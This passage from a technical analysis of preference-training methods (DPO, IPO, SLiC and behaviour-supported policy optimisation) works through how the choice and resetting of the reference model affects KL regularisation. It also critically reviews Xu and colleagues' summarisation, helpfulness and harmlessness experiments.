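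The second-order expansion around zero margin is exact for IPO. For DPO it gives $\log 2-\beta m/2+\beta^2m^2/8$, which is lowest at a margin of $2/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, that margin is 20, compared with IPO's target of 5. DPO therefore restrains the model less than IPO near the reference at the same $\beta$. The experiments of Tang and colleagues are consistent with this: IPO did best with $\beta$ around 1 in their notation, and DPO with $\beta$ around 10. SLiC has no squared term near zero and doesn't restrain the model at all until the margin reaches $1/\beta$.

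Now suppose the reference model writes both answers, $y$ and $y'$, independently. The margin is the difference between $s(y)$ and $s(y')$, their changes in log-probability. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[m^2]=\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(s).$$

The trained model's probabilities must add up to 1, which means that $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{s}]=1$. For small $s$, $e^s\approx 1+s+s^2/2$, and therefore

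$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\approx-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s^2].$$

The KL divergence averages $s$ over the trained model's answers, which is the same as averaging $e^s s$ over the reference's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^s s]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s^2]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s^2].$$

Because the mean of $s$ is so small, its variance is nearly equal to $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s^2]$. Combining these results gives

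$$\mathbb{E}[m^2]\approx 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For example, suppose the reference model chooses between two answers with equal probability and the trained model chooses the first 55% of the time. The expected squared margin is 0.0201 and four times the KL divergence is 0.0200. If the trained model chooses the first answer 90% of the time, the figures are 2.41 and 1.47, so the approximation is poor.

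If another model writes the pairs, the first step still holds, but the variance is now over that model's answers. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the variance. Suppose the answers in a public dataset belong to a group that the reference writes once in 1,000 times, and training raises the probability of each by a factor of 500. The trained model now writes such answers half the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 2.8. Yet $s$ is 6.2 for every answer in the group, so the margin between any two of them is zero and the loss is the same as before training. Pairs written by the reference would have only a small effect on the loss. About one pair in 500 would contain one answer from the group and one from outside it, and the mean squared margin would be about 0.1, whereas the small-change formula predicts 11. After a change that large, the developer needs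 new pairs written by the trained model.

Tang and colleagues built a numerical example in which the mismatch affects the optimisation. The trained model is a copy of the reference shifted by an adjustable amount, and the samples come from a different distribution. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero when the shift is zero. But the squared penalty also has several other local minima, some far from zero shift, and gradient descent could settle in one of these while the KL divergence is still large.

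They also tracked the two quantities while training on a public summarisation dataset. In the range where both rose together, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32, and half the mean squared margin went from about 0.03 to 3. If the changes were small and the pairs were sampled from the reference model, half the mean squared margin would be twice the KL divergence, but here it was only about a tenth of the divergence. Some of the shortfall must come from the size of the changes, since a divergence of 32 is not small, so these measurements do not isolate the effect of where the pairs came from.

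Using two answers per prompt also affects how close the model stays to the reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a pairwise squared loss with a single-answer version used to train the Kimi models, which sets each answer's reward against the average reward for its prompt. Both take their answers from the reference. The pairwise loss subtracts one $s$ from another, so the mean of $s$ cancels. The single-answer loss doesn't, so it also penalises the mean, which is minus the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model. This adds $\beta^2$ times that divergence squared to the loss, which keeps the model closer to the reference but also moves the minimum of the loss away from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

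None of this proves that the reference has to be the model that wrote the answers. Tang and colleagues show that when the samples come from the trained model itself, the gradient of the squared penalty is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence at any distance from the reference. For independent pairs, with the samples held fixed, the factor is again four:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla m^2\big]=4\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

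On-policy training with a fixed reference meets this condition. Its squared penalty correctly limits the distance from the starting model, even though the starting model wrote none of the answers. The argument for BPO must therefore be that this is the wrong distance to limit. New labels compare answers that the behaviour model writes, so they give little information about a model that writes very different ones. Limiting the distance from the starting model does not ensure that the trained model stays near the behaviour model, because two models can be equally far from the starting model and still far from each other.

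Huang and colleagues separate the reference from the behaviour model more sharply. One method they analyse keeps a recent copy of the trained model as the reference for several updates, while the trained model writes fresh samples at every update. Their convergence guarantee, which covers a simplified class of models, extends to this method. On their account, the reference must be recent but need not be the model that wrote the current batch.

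### One update per phase

At the on-policy extreme, where $F=T$ and $K=1$, the algorithm copies the trained model, collects one batch, takes one step and copies the model again. The trained model and the reference have identical weights when the gradient is computed. Every margin is exactly zero, and the pushes on the margin become

$$\text{DPO: }\ \frac{\beta}{2},\qquad \text{IPO: }\ \frac1\beta,\qquad \text{SLiC: }\ \beta.$$

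The three losses now give the same update direction and differ only in step length. With $\beta=0.1$, the factors are 0.05, 10 and 0.1. The coefficient $\beta$ is now part of the learning rate, and for DPO and SLiC a larger value makes the model move further, which is the opposite of its usual effect. The gradient of $m^2$ is $2m\nabla m$, which is zero here, so the loss does not pull the model toward the reference.

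The direction itself has a simple meaning. Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $g(y)=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Averaged over the judge's possible labels, the gradient of the margin for a pair is $(2p-1)(g(y)-g(y'))$. The two answers come from the same model and are interchangeable, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla m]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2p-1)\,g(y)\big]=4\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y')\,g(y)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}[g(y)].$$

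The last term is zero, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1. Now define $W$ as the rate at which the trained model's answers beat those of its frozen copy:

$$W(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\ y'\sim\pi_\beta}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

At the moment of copying, the gradient of $W$ is $\mathbb{E}[p(y\succ y')\,g(y)]$, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla m]=4\nabla W$. Multiplying by DPO's factor of $\beta/2$ gives

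$$\text{expected DPO step}\ \propto\ 2\beta\,\nabla W,$$

where the constant of proportionality is the learning rate. For IPO the multiplier is $4/\beta$ and for SLiC it is $4\beta$. At every update, then, the model takes a step towards beating its current self, starting from a win rate of 50%, and nothing in the step refers to any earlier version.

A fixed reference would add exactly one thing. If the reference is the starting model and the trained model writes all the answers, the IPO step is proportional to

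$$\frac4\beta\,\nabla\Big[W-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})\Big].$$

The two results above, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla m]=4\nabla W$ and $\mathbb{E}[\nabla m^2]=4\nabla\mathrm{KL}$, imply that in fully on-policy training, replacing the reference with the behaviour model removes the KL term and leaves the rest unchanged. The trained model still stays close to the behaviour model, but only because it takes a single step before it is copied to the behaviour model again. It would also stay close with any other reference and the same step size.

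Xu and colleagues' results give some support to the prediction that the losses become interchangeable. On summarisation, the DPO, IPO and SLiC versions of on-policy BPO had win rates within 0.9 percentage points of one another, compared with a spread of 6.5 points when the reference was fixed. The on-policy and fixed-reference spreads were 3.8 and 4.2 points on helpfulness, and 3.0 and 5.1 on harmlessness, so only the summarisation result is clear.

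This derivation assumes a single trained model, as in the printed algorithm. The experiments trained an ensemble of five LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen language model, and merged them for use. The derivation still holds if each adapter's reference is a copy of that adapter. If the reference is the merged model, each adapter usually has a non-zero margin against it, and DPO and IPO pull the adapters towards their average. The printed algorithm does not specify which reference the ensemble uses.

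Reinforcement learning has the same limiting case. PPO's clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch, because the probability ratio is then 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), uses a version of GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. It makes only one update per batch, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, which has no clipping.

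The pull towards the behaviour model returns when each phase has more updates. At the start of a phase the trained model and the behaviour model are identical, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. As the trained model moves away, an IPO update comes to approximate a gradient ascent step on $W-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. For DPO the coefficient on the divergence is $\beta/4$, which is consistent with the weaker pull found above. A run with two phases of 300 updates each is therefore pulled towards the behaviour model in a way that a fully on-policy run is not, even though the on-policy run refreshes its reference far more often.

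### What several phases add up to

The pull within each phase doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. Suppose that every phase runs until it reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the latest copy as the reference. The first phase multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them to add up to 1. The second does the same to the result of the first:

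$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

After $k$ phases,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\Big).$$

This is the optimum for a single run with the starting model as a fixed reference and a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Ackermann et al. and Huang et al. both derive this result. With $\beta=0.1$ and two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2, one phase multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and two phases multiply them by $e^4$, or about 55.

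In a run with resets, $\beta$ therefore controls how far the model moves in each phase, and the number of phases helps determine how far it moves in total. Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 regardless of the number of phases. If every phase had reached its optimum, two phases would have been equivalent to a fixed-reference run with $\beta = 0.05$, and six phases to one with $\beta \approx 0.017$. So runs that have the same $\beta$ but different numbers of phases also differ in how far the objective lets the model move.

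The equivalence requires the reward to stay the same from phase to phase. It does under the Bradley–Terry model with one consistent judge, because each answer has a fixed reward regardless of which answer it is compared with. DPO assumes this model, but IPO instead uses as its reward an answer's average chance of being preferred to the behaviour model's answers, which change after a reset. If one answer scores higher than another only because it does better against some weak third answer, its advantage disappears once the model stops producing the third answer. Running IPO for $k$ phases therefore isn't generally equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $k$.

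Each phase also has to reach its optimum, and in practice phases often stop far short. Huang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning runs commonly take one to four gradient steps before collecting new samples, whereas their theory requires an accurate solution in each phase because errors carry over to the next. A one-step phase is the limiting case described in the previous section, where $\beta$ rescales the step and dividing $\beta$ by the number of phases has no meaning.

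Two training runs can have the same optimum but learn from different data. Suppose the starting model writes a certain answer once in 1,000 times, and its reward is 0.2 higher than that of every other answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the first phase raises its frequency to about 7 in 1,000, so the second batch of pairs contains it about seven times as often as the first. An offline run at $\beta=0.05$ has the same optimum as the phased run, about 52 in 1,000, but trains on pairs in which the answer hardly appears.

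Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on summarisation. They used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model against a learned reward model, and measured true quality with a separate gold reward model. They compared a run with $\beta=0.3$ and a reference reset every 200 updates to a fixed-reference run with $\beta=0.06$, a fifth of that value. After 1,200 updates the learned reward was roughly the same in both runs, as the formula predicts. The gold reward was clearly higher with resets, and no fixed value of $\beta$ they tried matched the run with resets.

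They also kept the reference fixed and lowered the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in the $i$-th stretch of training, so that the optimum matched that of the resets at each stage. This did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than the resets. Their explanation is that a penalty measured from the latest copy keeps the model near the region it has just reached, where the reward model is still accurate, while a weaker penalty measured from the starting model lets it leave that region in any direction. Fresh answers can't explain the difference, because both runs sampled from the current model. But the test used reinforcement learning with one small model, and training with a direct alignment loss on newly labelled pairs involves no separate reward model that could become inaccurate outside that region.

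## How is an offline method converted with one extra data-collection phase?

An offline run on the starting model's own answers has one annotation phase ($F=1$), so adding another makes $F=2$. This requires no extra labels, because the developer holds back half of the labelling budget until training is halfway through, then uses it to label answers from the half-trained model. That model also becomes the new reference.

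### The procedure

Xu and colleagues tried this on summarisation with 600 updates of 16 pairs each, or 9,600 pairs in all. An offline run would label all of them before the first update. With two phases, the run goes like this:

1. Have the starting model write 4,800 pairs of answers, and label them.
2. Train on these pairs for 300 updates, with the starting model as the reference.
3. Freeze a copy of the trained model.
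4. Have the copy write two answers to each of 4,800 prompts, and label these pairs.
5. Compute the copy's log-probabilities for the new answers, and use them in the loss where the starting model's used to go.
6. Continue training the same model on the new pairs for the remaining 300 updates.

The helpfulness runs had 150 updates of 64 pairs, also 9,600 pairs in total. Each phase again gets 4,800 pairs, so the switch comes at update 75.

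The loss, $\beta$, the number of labels and the number of updates all stay the same. Step 5 is easy to overlook because code for offline DPO normally loads the starting model as the reference, and if nobody changes that setting, the second phase is ordinary online DPO. The sampling settings in step 4 matter too. Lanchantin and colleagues sample at temperature 1 with no truncation, so the answers follow the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely words, makes the behaviour model a narrower distribution than the reference.

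Step 6 continues from the half-trained model instead of going back to the starting model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares these choices by using repeated cycles of DPO to train personas such as misanthropy into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In both cases, the reference model was the one the cycle started from. The personas grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous one, but not when each restarted from the initial model. Progress from one phase to the next therefore depends on keeping the trained weights as well as collecting new pairs, though unwanted traits can build up in the same way.

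### Choices the procedure leaves open

The BPO paper's algorithm uses plain gradient descent, but most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each step by a running average of past squared gradients. A reset can increase DPO's gradient on a pair about fourfold, as in the earlier example of a margin of 20. At Adam's usual setting, the running average takes around 1,000 updates to adjust, so if the developer keeps the old averages, the first updates after the reset may be too large. If the developer clears them, the first step moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient, so the phase should begin with a short warm-up.

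The learning-rate schedule determines how much the second batch of labels can influence the model. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to zero over the whole run, the first half of training gets 82% of the summed learning rate, and the second half of the labels has little effect despite costing just as much. Restarting the schedule for the second half treats the halves equally but lets the model move further overall. *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) uses a schedule between these two to train a model that describes videos. It runs six rounds of DPO, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ in the first two, half that in the third and a tenth of the initial rate in the last three.

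A developer also has to decide whether to reuse the old pairs. BPO discards each pair after one update. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a method for image generators, mixes the original human-labelled pairs into every later round, at a ratio of 0.25 to the newly generated ones, so that the model does not forget them. However, the new reference has already learned those pairs. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset. It was −25 before their model trained on the dataset and +84 afterwards. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO would give almost no weight to a pair that had changed that much. Resetting the reference restores the pair's full weight, although there is little left to learn from it.

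Prompts are easier to reuse than answers because the current model writes new answers to them. The video-captioning recipe reuses the same videos in every round, while SAIL uses a new set of prompts each time.

### What the sweep over F found

Xu and colleagues varied the number of phases while keeping the total number of labels constant:

| Task | $F$ | Updates per phase | Pairs per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
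| Summarisation | 1 | 600 | 9,600 |
| | 2 | 300 | 4,800 |
| | 6 | 100 | 1,600 |
| | 15 | 40 | 640 |
| | 600 | 1 | 16 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 150 | 9,600 |
| | 2 | 75 | 4,800 |
| | 3 | 50 | 3,200 |
| | 150 | 1 | 64 |

They used only the DPO loss here. The results are win rates against human-written answers, averaged over three runs, with one reward model both labelling the pairs and judging the outcome:

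| Method | Reference model | Summarisation | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO ($F=1$) | starting model | 72.0 ± 2.4% | 82.2 ± 4.4% |
| BPO with $F=2$ | starting model, then copy | 80.2 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 1.4% |
| On-policy DPO | starting model | 77.2 ± 0.4% | 90.6 ± 0.9% |

Adding a second data-collection phase raised the win rate by 8.2 points on summarisation and 6.9 on helpfulness. The helpfulness gain is inflated because one of the three offline runs scored only 76.0%, while the others scored 84.8% and 85.8%. Win rates rose further with more phases, reaching 89.5% on summarisation and 93.5% on helpfulness with fully on-policy BPO. A single extra phase therefore achieved about half of the gain from offline to fully on-policy training on summarisation, and about 60% on helpfulness.

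Xu and colleagues also report that BPO with two data-collection phases significantly outperforms on-policy DPO on summarisation and matches it on helpfulness. But its 3-point lead on summarisation is not much larger than the spread among the two-phase runs, and it trails by 1.5 points on helpfulness, so it is safer to say that the two methods performed about equally well. This is still striking, because BPO collected labels only twice, while on-policy DPO collected new ones at every update.

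It is harder to say what produced the gain, because going from $F=1$ to $F=2$ changes both the sampler and the reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models repeated preference training with a separate parameter for how far each one follows the current model. A run with two phases and a fixed reference would show how much the new answers contribute by themselves, but the published sweep does not include one. Ideally it would include two, at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, because two completed phases at 0.1 with an updated reference have the same optimum as a single fixed-reference run at 0.05.

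Kim and colleagues' sDPO experiment updated the reference model without collecting new answers. They split existing preference data into two parts, trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on the first, and used the result as the reference for training on the second. Updating the reference brought no gain by itself. With a random split, the model averaged 72.56 on four standard benchmarks, against 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. It reached 74.31 only when the easier dataset came first.

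This is only indirect evidence about BPO. The benchmarks measure the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers, which may miss improvements in the text it generates. The new reference also did not generate the pairs in the second part, so the experiment did not test whether matching the reference to the behaviour model helps.

### When other models wrote the first dataset

Many developers start from a public dataset. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes two passes of DPO with $\beta=0.1$ over pairs from UltraFeedback and MagPie, which contain answers from other models. With such a dataset, the first phase has no behaviour model that could serve as the reference, because the answers may come from several models, and developers cannot get the log-probabilities that the loss needs from some commercial models.

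The simplest solution is to run the first phase as ordinary offline DPO, with the starting model as the reference, and to follow BPO from the second phase onwards, using the behaviour model as the reference. That behaviour model is the copy frozen at the halfway point. It generates all the new answers, so the source of the old ones doesn't matter.

What the copy has learned by then does depend on the old writers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the model that minimises the DPO loss when preferred answers come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and rejected answers from another, $\pi_l$:

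$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If an answer is 1.2 times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, the ideal first phase with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies its weight by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6. This happens whether judges like the answer or the model that wrote the preferred answers tended to write that way. When a single model writes both answers, its probability for $y$ appears in both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ and cancels from their ratio, leaving only the effect of the judge's choices. A second phase on the copy's own answers therefore gives a cleaner signal about preferences than the public data did.

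Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the public prompts but replacing the public answers with labelled answers from the starting model. This costs more, and it works badly if the starting model rarely writes good answers. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the Zephyr model did best when trained first on the public dataset and then on its own answers, which is the order the conversion produces.

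Outside answers can also appear in later phases. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, train a small model to carry out tasks on websites. When the small model fails at a task, GPT-4o tries it. If GPT-4o succeeds, its attempt becomes the preferred answer and the small model's becomes the rejected one. The reference is the latest small model, so it matches the model that produced the rejected answer but not the one that produced the preferred answer.

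*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives a reason to reset the reference even then. If a preferred answer is very unlikely under a fixed reference, the margin can grow so large that DPO stops learning from the pair. Resetting the reference at the start of each stage prevents this. The reset lets DPO use the outside answers without making them typical of what the model would write itself.

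### How old can the answers be?

With two phases, the answers are about 300 updates old by the end of the run. Lanchantin and colleagues tested shorter delays by varying how often they copied the trained model to the one that writes the answers:

| Updates between copies | Math500 (reference moves too) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (reference fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| 5 | not tested | 78.7% |
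| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |

On mathematics, copying the trained weights to the generating model every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update. These semi-online runs updated the reference model along with the generating model, as BPO does. On general requests, copying every 5 or 10 updates lowered AlpacaEval scores only slightly. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, copying every 10 updates scored 43.0, compared with 50.4 for online training, but the two scored almost the same when an older GPT-4 model was the judge. The instability at 100 updates may have arisen because the model would have trained on each pair about three times.

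None of these runs had as few as two phases. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) came closer when it trained small Pythia models on summarisation for 256 updates of 512 samples each, generating between 1 and 64 batches at a time. With 64 batches at a time, the run had only four phases, and Online DPO was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. PPO did best when every batch was fresh, but its performance fell much more as the answers got older.

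The policy's size made a large difference. The 410-million-parameter model did clearly worse at some of the longer delays, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its best result even with four phases. Enlarging the reward model did not make training more tolerant of delay. To find out why DPO tolerates old answers, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried fine-tuning on only the better of two samples. That method got worse as the answers aged, so DPO's tolerance may come from comparing a good answer with a bad one. All of these runs kept the starting model as the reference, so training with few phases can work without resetting the reference. Nobody has tested whether a reset would have improved these runs.

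The number of updates since the model was last copied is a poor measure of how outdated the copy is across studies, because learning rates and the amount of data used between copies differ. A four-phase run in these experiments uses about 32,800 samples between copies, while BPO with two phases uses 4,800 pairs. The KL divergence between the trained model and the copy that generated the answers would be a better guide to when to start the next phase.

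Old answers cause an additional problem for policy-gradient methods, which correct for an answer's age by weighting it by how much more likely it has become since the old model wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that after a long delay a few answers receive very large weights and dominate the update. Lowering the learning rate when this happens kept training stable with answers 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on mathematics and programming while reusing old samples. DPO, IPO and SLiC don't use these weights, so they avoid this problem.

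### Labelling cost and delay

A second phase mainly adds time rather than labels. If annotators took one day to return a batch, a run with two phases would wait two days for labels, and a run with 600 phases would wait 600 days. With an automatic labeller the wait is short, but generation and training can still delay each other because, as Lambert notes, one long answer can delay a whole batch.

Asynchronous training reduces waiting by generating the next batch of answers while the model trains on the previous one. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, using answers that were one update old. It reached the same win rate as the synchronous run, 57.2%, in 38% less time. A smaller model solved 52.6% of school mathematics problems after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. *Trajectory Balance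 with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a loss designed for older data and reports gains in speed and performance over online DPO. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training without training on outdated answers.

Human labelling can also overlap with training. In the 600-update run, the developer could freeze a copy of the model at update 200 and send its answers to the annotators while training continued on the remaining 1,600 pairs. The labels would arrive at about update 300, when the answers were 100 updates old. The developer would then have to choose which model to use as the reference. BPO's rule points to the copy from update 200 because it wrote the answers, but the trained model would have changed since then, so the margins would no longer start at zero. They would start at zero with the model from update 300, but the reference would then differ from the behaviour model.

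Another way to fill the waiting time is to train on the same labels again. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that two or three updates on each batch gave the smaller models a higher win rate from the same number of samples, but also left them further from the starting model at any given win rate.

Developers can also choose which labels to pay for. In the web-agent experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each call to GPT-4o costs money, and many are wasted because GPT-4o also fails the task. Before each call, their system estimates from past attempts whether GPT-4o is likely to succeed. It then trains on only the most informative steps of each attempt. On a stream of 125 tasks, this reduced the calls from 87 to 65 and roughly halved the computation for training. The small model completed about 40 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 37 or 38 under plain DPO and 30 with no training.

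### Recent recipes with a few rounds

Among recent recipes, *SAEExplainer* (2026) is closest to the conversion with $F=2$. It uses two rounds of DPO to train a language model to explain the features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler parts, finds in another model. The starting model generates the pairs and serves as the reference in the first round, and the resulting model does both in the second.

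*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also alternates between building pairs and training on them, but its reference is the frozen model from initialisation. The recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | Rounds | Who writes the pairs | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEExplainer* | 2 | starting model, then round-one model | the model that wrote the pairs |
| Tang and colleagues (video captions) | 6 | latest model | latest model |
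| He and colleagues (images) | 1 on public pairs, then 2 or 3 | latest model, with some public pairs mixed in | latest model |
| Zhang and colleagues (web agents) | one for each successful GPT-4o attempt | GPT-4o and latest model | latest model |
| *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* | several | current model | model at initialisation |

Many of these recipes reset the reference, but mostly as part of a working system, without a comparison against a fixed reference on the same new pairs. The most explicit reason for resetting comes from the video-captioning recipe, in which the model stopped improving after about 1,000 updates in a single round. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the growing gap between the trained model and the reference that generated its pairs. Six rounds, along with the earlier supervised training, reduced the rate of missing or invented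 events from 50.7% to 22.9%.

The image recipe uses a few rounds of training to get more from a small set of human labels. It starts with 50,000 labelled pairs, then has the model rank its own images by how much their probability has changed from the original model. The original model remains the baseline for ranking even though the reference in the training loss changes. On ImageReward, an automatic measure of human preference, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.07 after the first phase and 0.11, 0.17 and 0.23 after the next three. Ordinary DPO on about 800,000 labelled pairs scored 0.21 on ImageReward and remained slightly ahead on a second measure, PickScore.

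Using the model's own judgements also makes it riskier to reset the reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if wrong labels have made the model worse, using it as the next reference carries the error into the next round's objective, where it can grow. The paper instead forms the reference by merging the current model with earlier ones. Training in two phases involves only one reset, so errors have less chance to build up, but a developer should still evaluate the half-trained model before freezing it as the reference.

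That evaluation can also guide what to label next. In the sycophancy recipe, the trained model sometimes answered in the voice of a person affected by the user's situation instead of as an assistant. One more round, with pairs in which the assistant's voice was preferred, fixed this. A dataset collected before training would have contained few examples of this fault, because it appeared only during training.

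## How large are the gains, and does closeness to the behaviour model cause them?

Using the behaviour model as the reference, as BPO does, raised the win rate of on-policy DPO from 77.2% to 89.5% on summarisation. This was the largest gain Xu and colleagues found over on-policy training with a fixed reference; on their other two tasks the gain was at most three points. The experiments also don't establish why BPO did better, because most of the evidence comes from fully on-policy runs, where BPO's loss did nothing to keep the trained model close to the behaviour model.

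### The main experiment

Xu and colleagues presented BPO in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They trained Gemma-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the TL;DR task, the model summarises Reddit posts. In the helpfulness task, it answers ordinary questions, such as how to register a car. In the harmlessness task, it replies in conversations where its reply could do harm, such as one with a user who plans to drink heavily on most days.

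For each task, they first fine-tuned the model on preferred answers, using 65,000 for TL;DR and 10,000 for each of the others. They then ran preference training on about 10,000 new prompts, using an open reward model, RM-deberta, instead of human annotators to pick the better answer in each pair. They also used RM-deberta to evaluate the finished models, counting an answer as a win if it scored above the human-written answer to the same prompt.

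Every run used $\beta=0.1$, the same learning rate and an ensemble of five LoRA adapters. The two kinds of on-policy run differed only in the reference, which ordinary on-policy training left at the starting model. The win rates are averages over three runs:

| Task | Loss | Offline | On-policy, fixed reference | On-policy BPO | BPO's lead over fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 72.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 12.3 |
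| | IPO | 68.5% | 83.7% | 88.6% | 4.9 |
| | SLiC | 74.0% | 82.6% | 89.3% | 6.7 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 82.2% | 90.6% | 93.5% | 2.9 |
| | IPO | 81.6% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 1.8 |
| | SLiC | 83.6% | 90.3% | 92.5% | 2.2 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 77.5% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 0.8 |
| | IPO | 90.1% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 1.8 |
| | SLiC | 90.1% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 1.5 |

The starting model won 38.8% of comparisons on TL;DR, 66.2% on Helpfulness and 51.2% on Harmlessness. Most of the improvement over it did not depend on changing the reference. Averaged over the nine rows, moving from offline to on-policy answers added 9.5 points, and changing the reference added another 3.9. DPO on TL;DR is the only row in which changing the reference added more than moving to on-policy answers.

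The published figures contain two apparent errors. The paper's main table gives 90.1% for SLiC with BPO on TL;DR, but that is the score of the third run alone, and the three runs average 89.3%. Offline IPO and offline SLiC also have identical Harmlessness scores in all three runs, which is very unlikely for two different losses. Neither affects the DPO results.

### Where the gain is small

On Helpfulness with IPO, the three fixed-reference runs scored 95.6%, 95.2% and 92.8%, and the three BPO runs scored 95.6%, 96.8% and 96.6%. About half of BPO's lead comes from the one weak fixed-reference run. On Harmlessness with IPO, BPO's whole lead comes from a single fixed-reference run that scored 90.8%. Without it, the fixed-reference average would be 96.4%, slightly above BPO's. Every BPO run beat every fixed-reference run in four of the nine rows (the three TL;DR rows and DPO on Helpfulness).

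Xu and colleagues also pooled the 27 runs of each method and computed confidence intervals for the median, the mean and a trimmed mean. BPO was clearly ahead on all three measures. The intervals reflect variation between random seeds, so they don't indicate how BPO would do with another model or another judge.

When a model already beats the human-written answer 97% of the time, this measure has little room to register an improvement. Direct comparisons between two trained models avoid the ceiling. Xu and colleagues ran them for DPO, again with RM-deberta as the judge:

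| BPO's win rate against | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 75.9 ± 1.5% | 78.0 ± 1.7% | 99.3 ± 0.5% |
| On-policy DPO, fixed reference | 70.4 ± 1.5% | 57.4 ± 5.1% | 79.9 ± 9.9% |

On Harmlessness, BPO's lead of 0.8 points corresponds to a win rate of about 80%, although the size of the win varied a lot between runs. On Helpfulness, BPO's win rate of 57.4% is not far above 50%. Shorter training may partly explain this. Helpfulness runs had 150 updates, compared with 625 for the other tasks, so the model may have moved less from its starting point. A reference fixed at that point would then have constrained it less.

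### A better fixed reference

The copies that BPO uses as references improve during training, and a better model may make a better reference whether or not it wrote the answers. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a model with on-policy BPO for a full run, then used it as the fixed reference in a new on-policy DPO run. This reference had a win rate of 91.5% on TL;DR and 93.8% on Helpfulness, well above the starting model's.

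On-policy DPO with this reference still did clearly worse than BPO on both tasks, and did not reliably beat on-policy DPO with the ordinary reference. Xu and colleagues report this result only as training curves. The poor result is surprising because a model that only imitated the new reference would have scored 91.5% on TL;DR.

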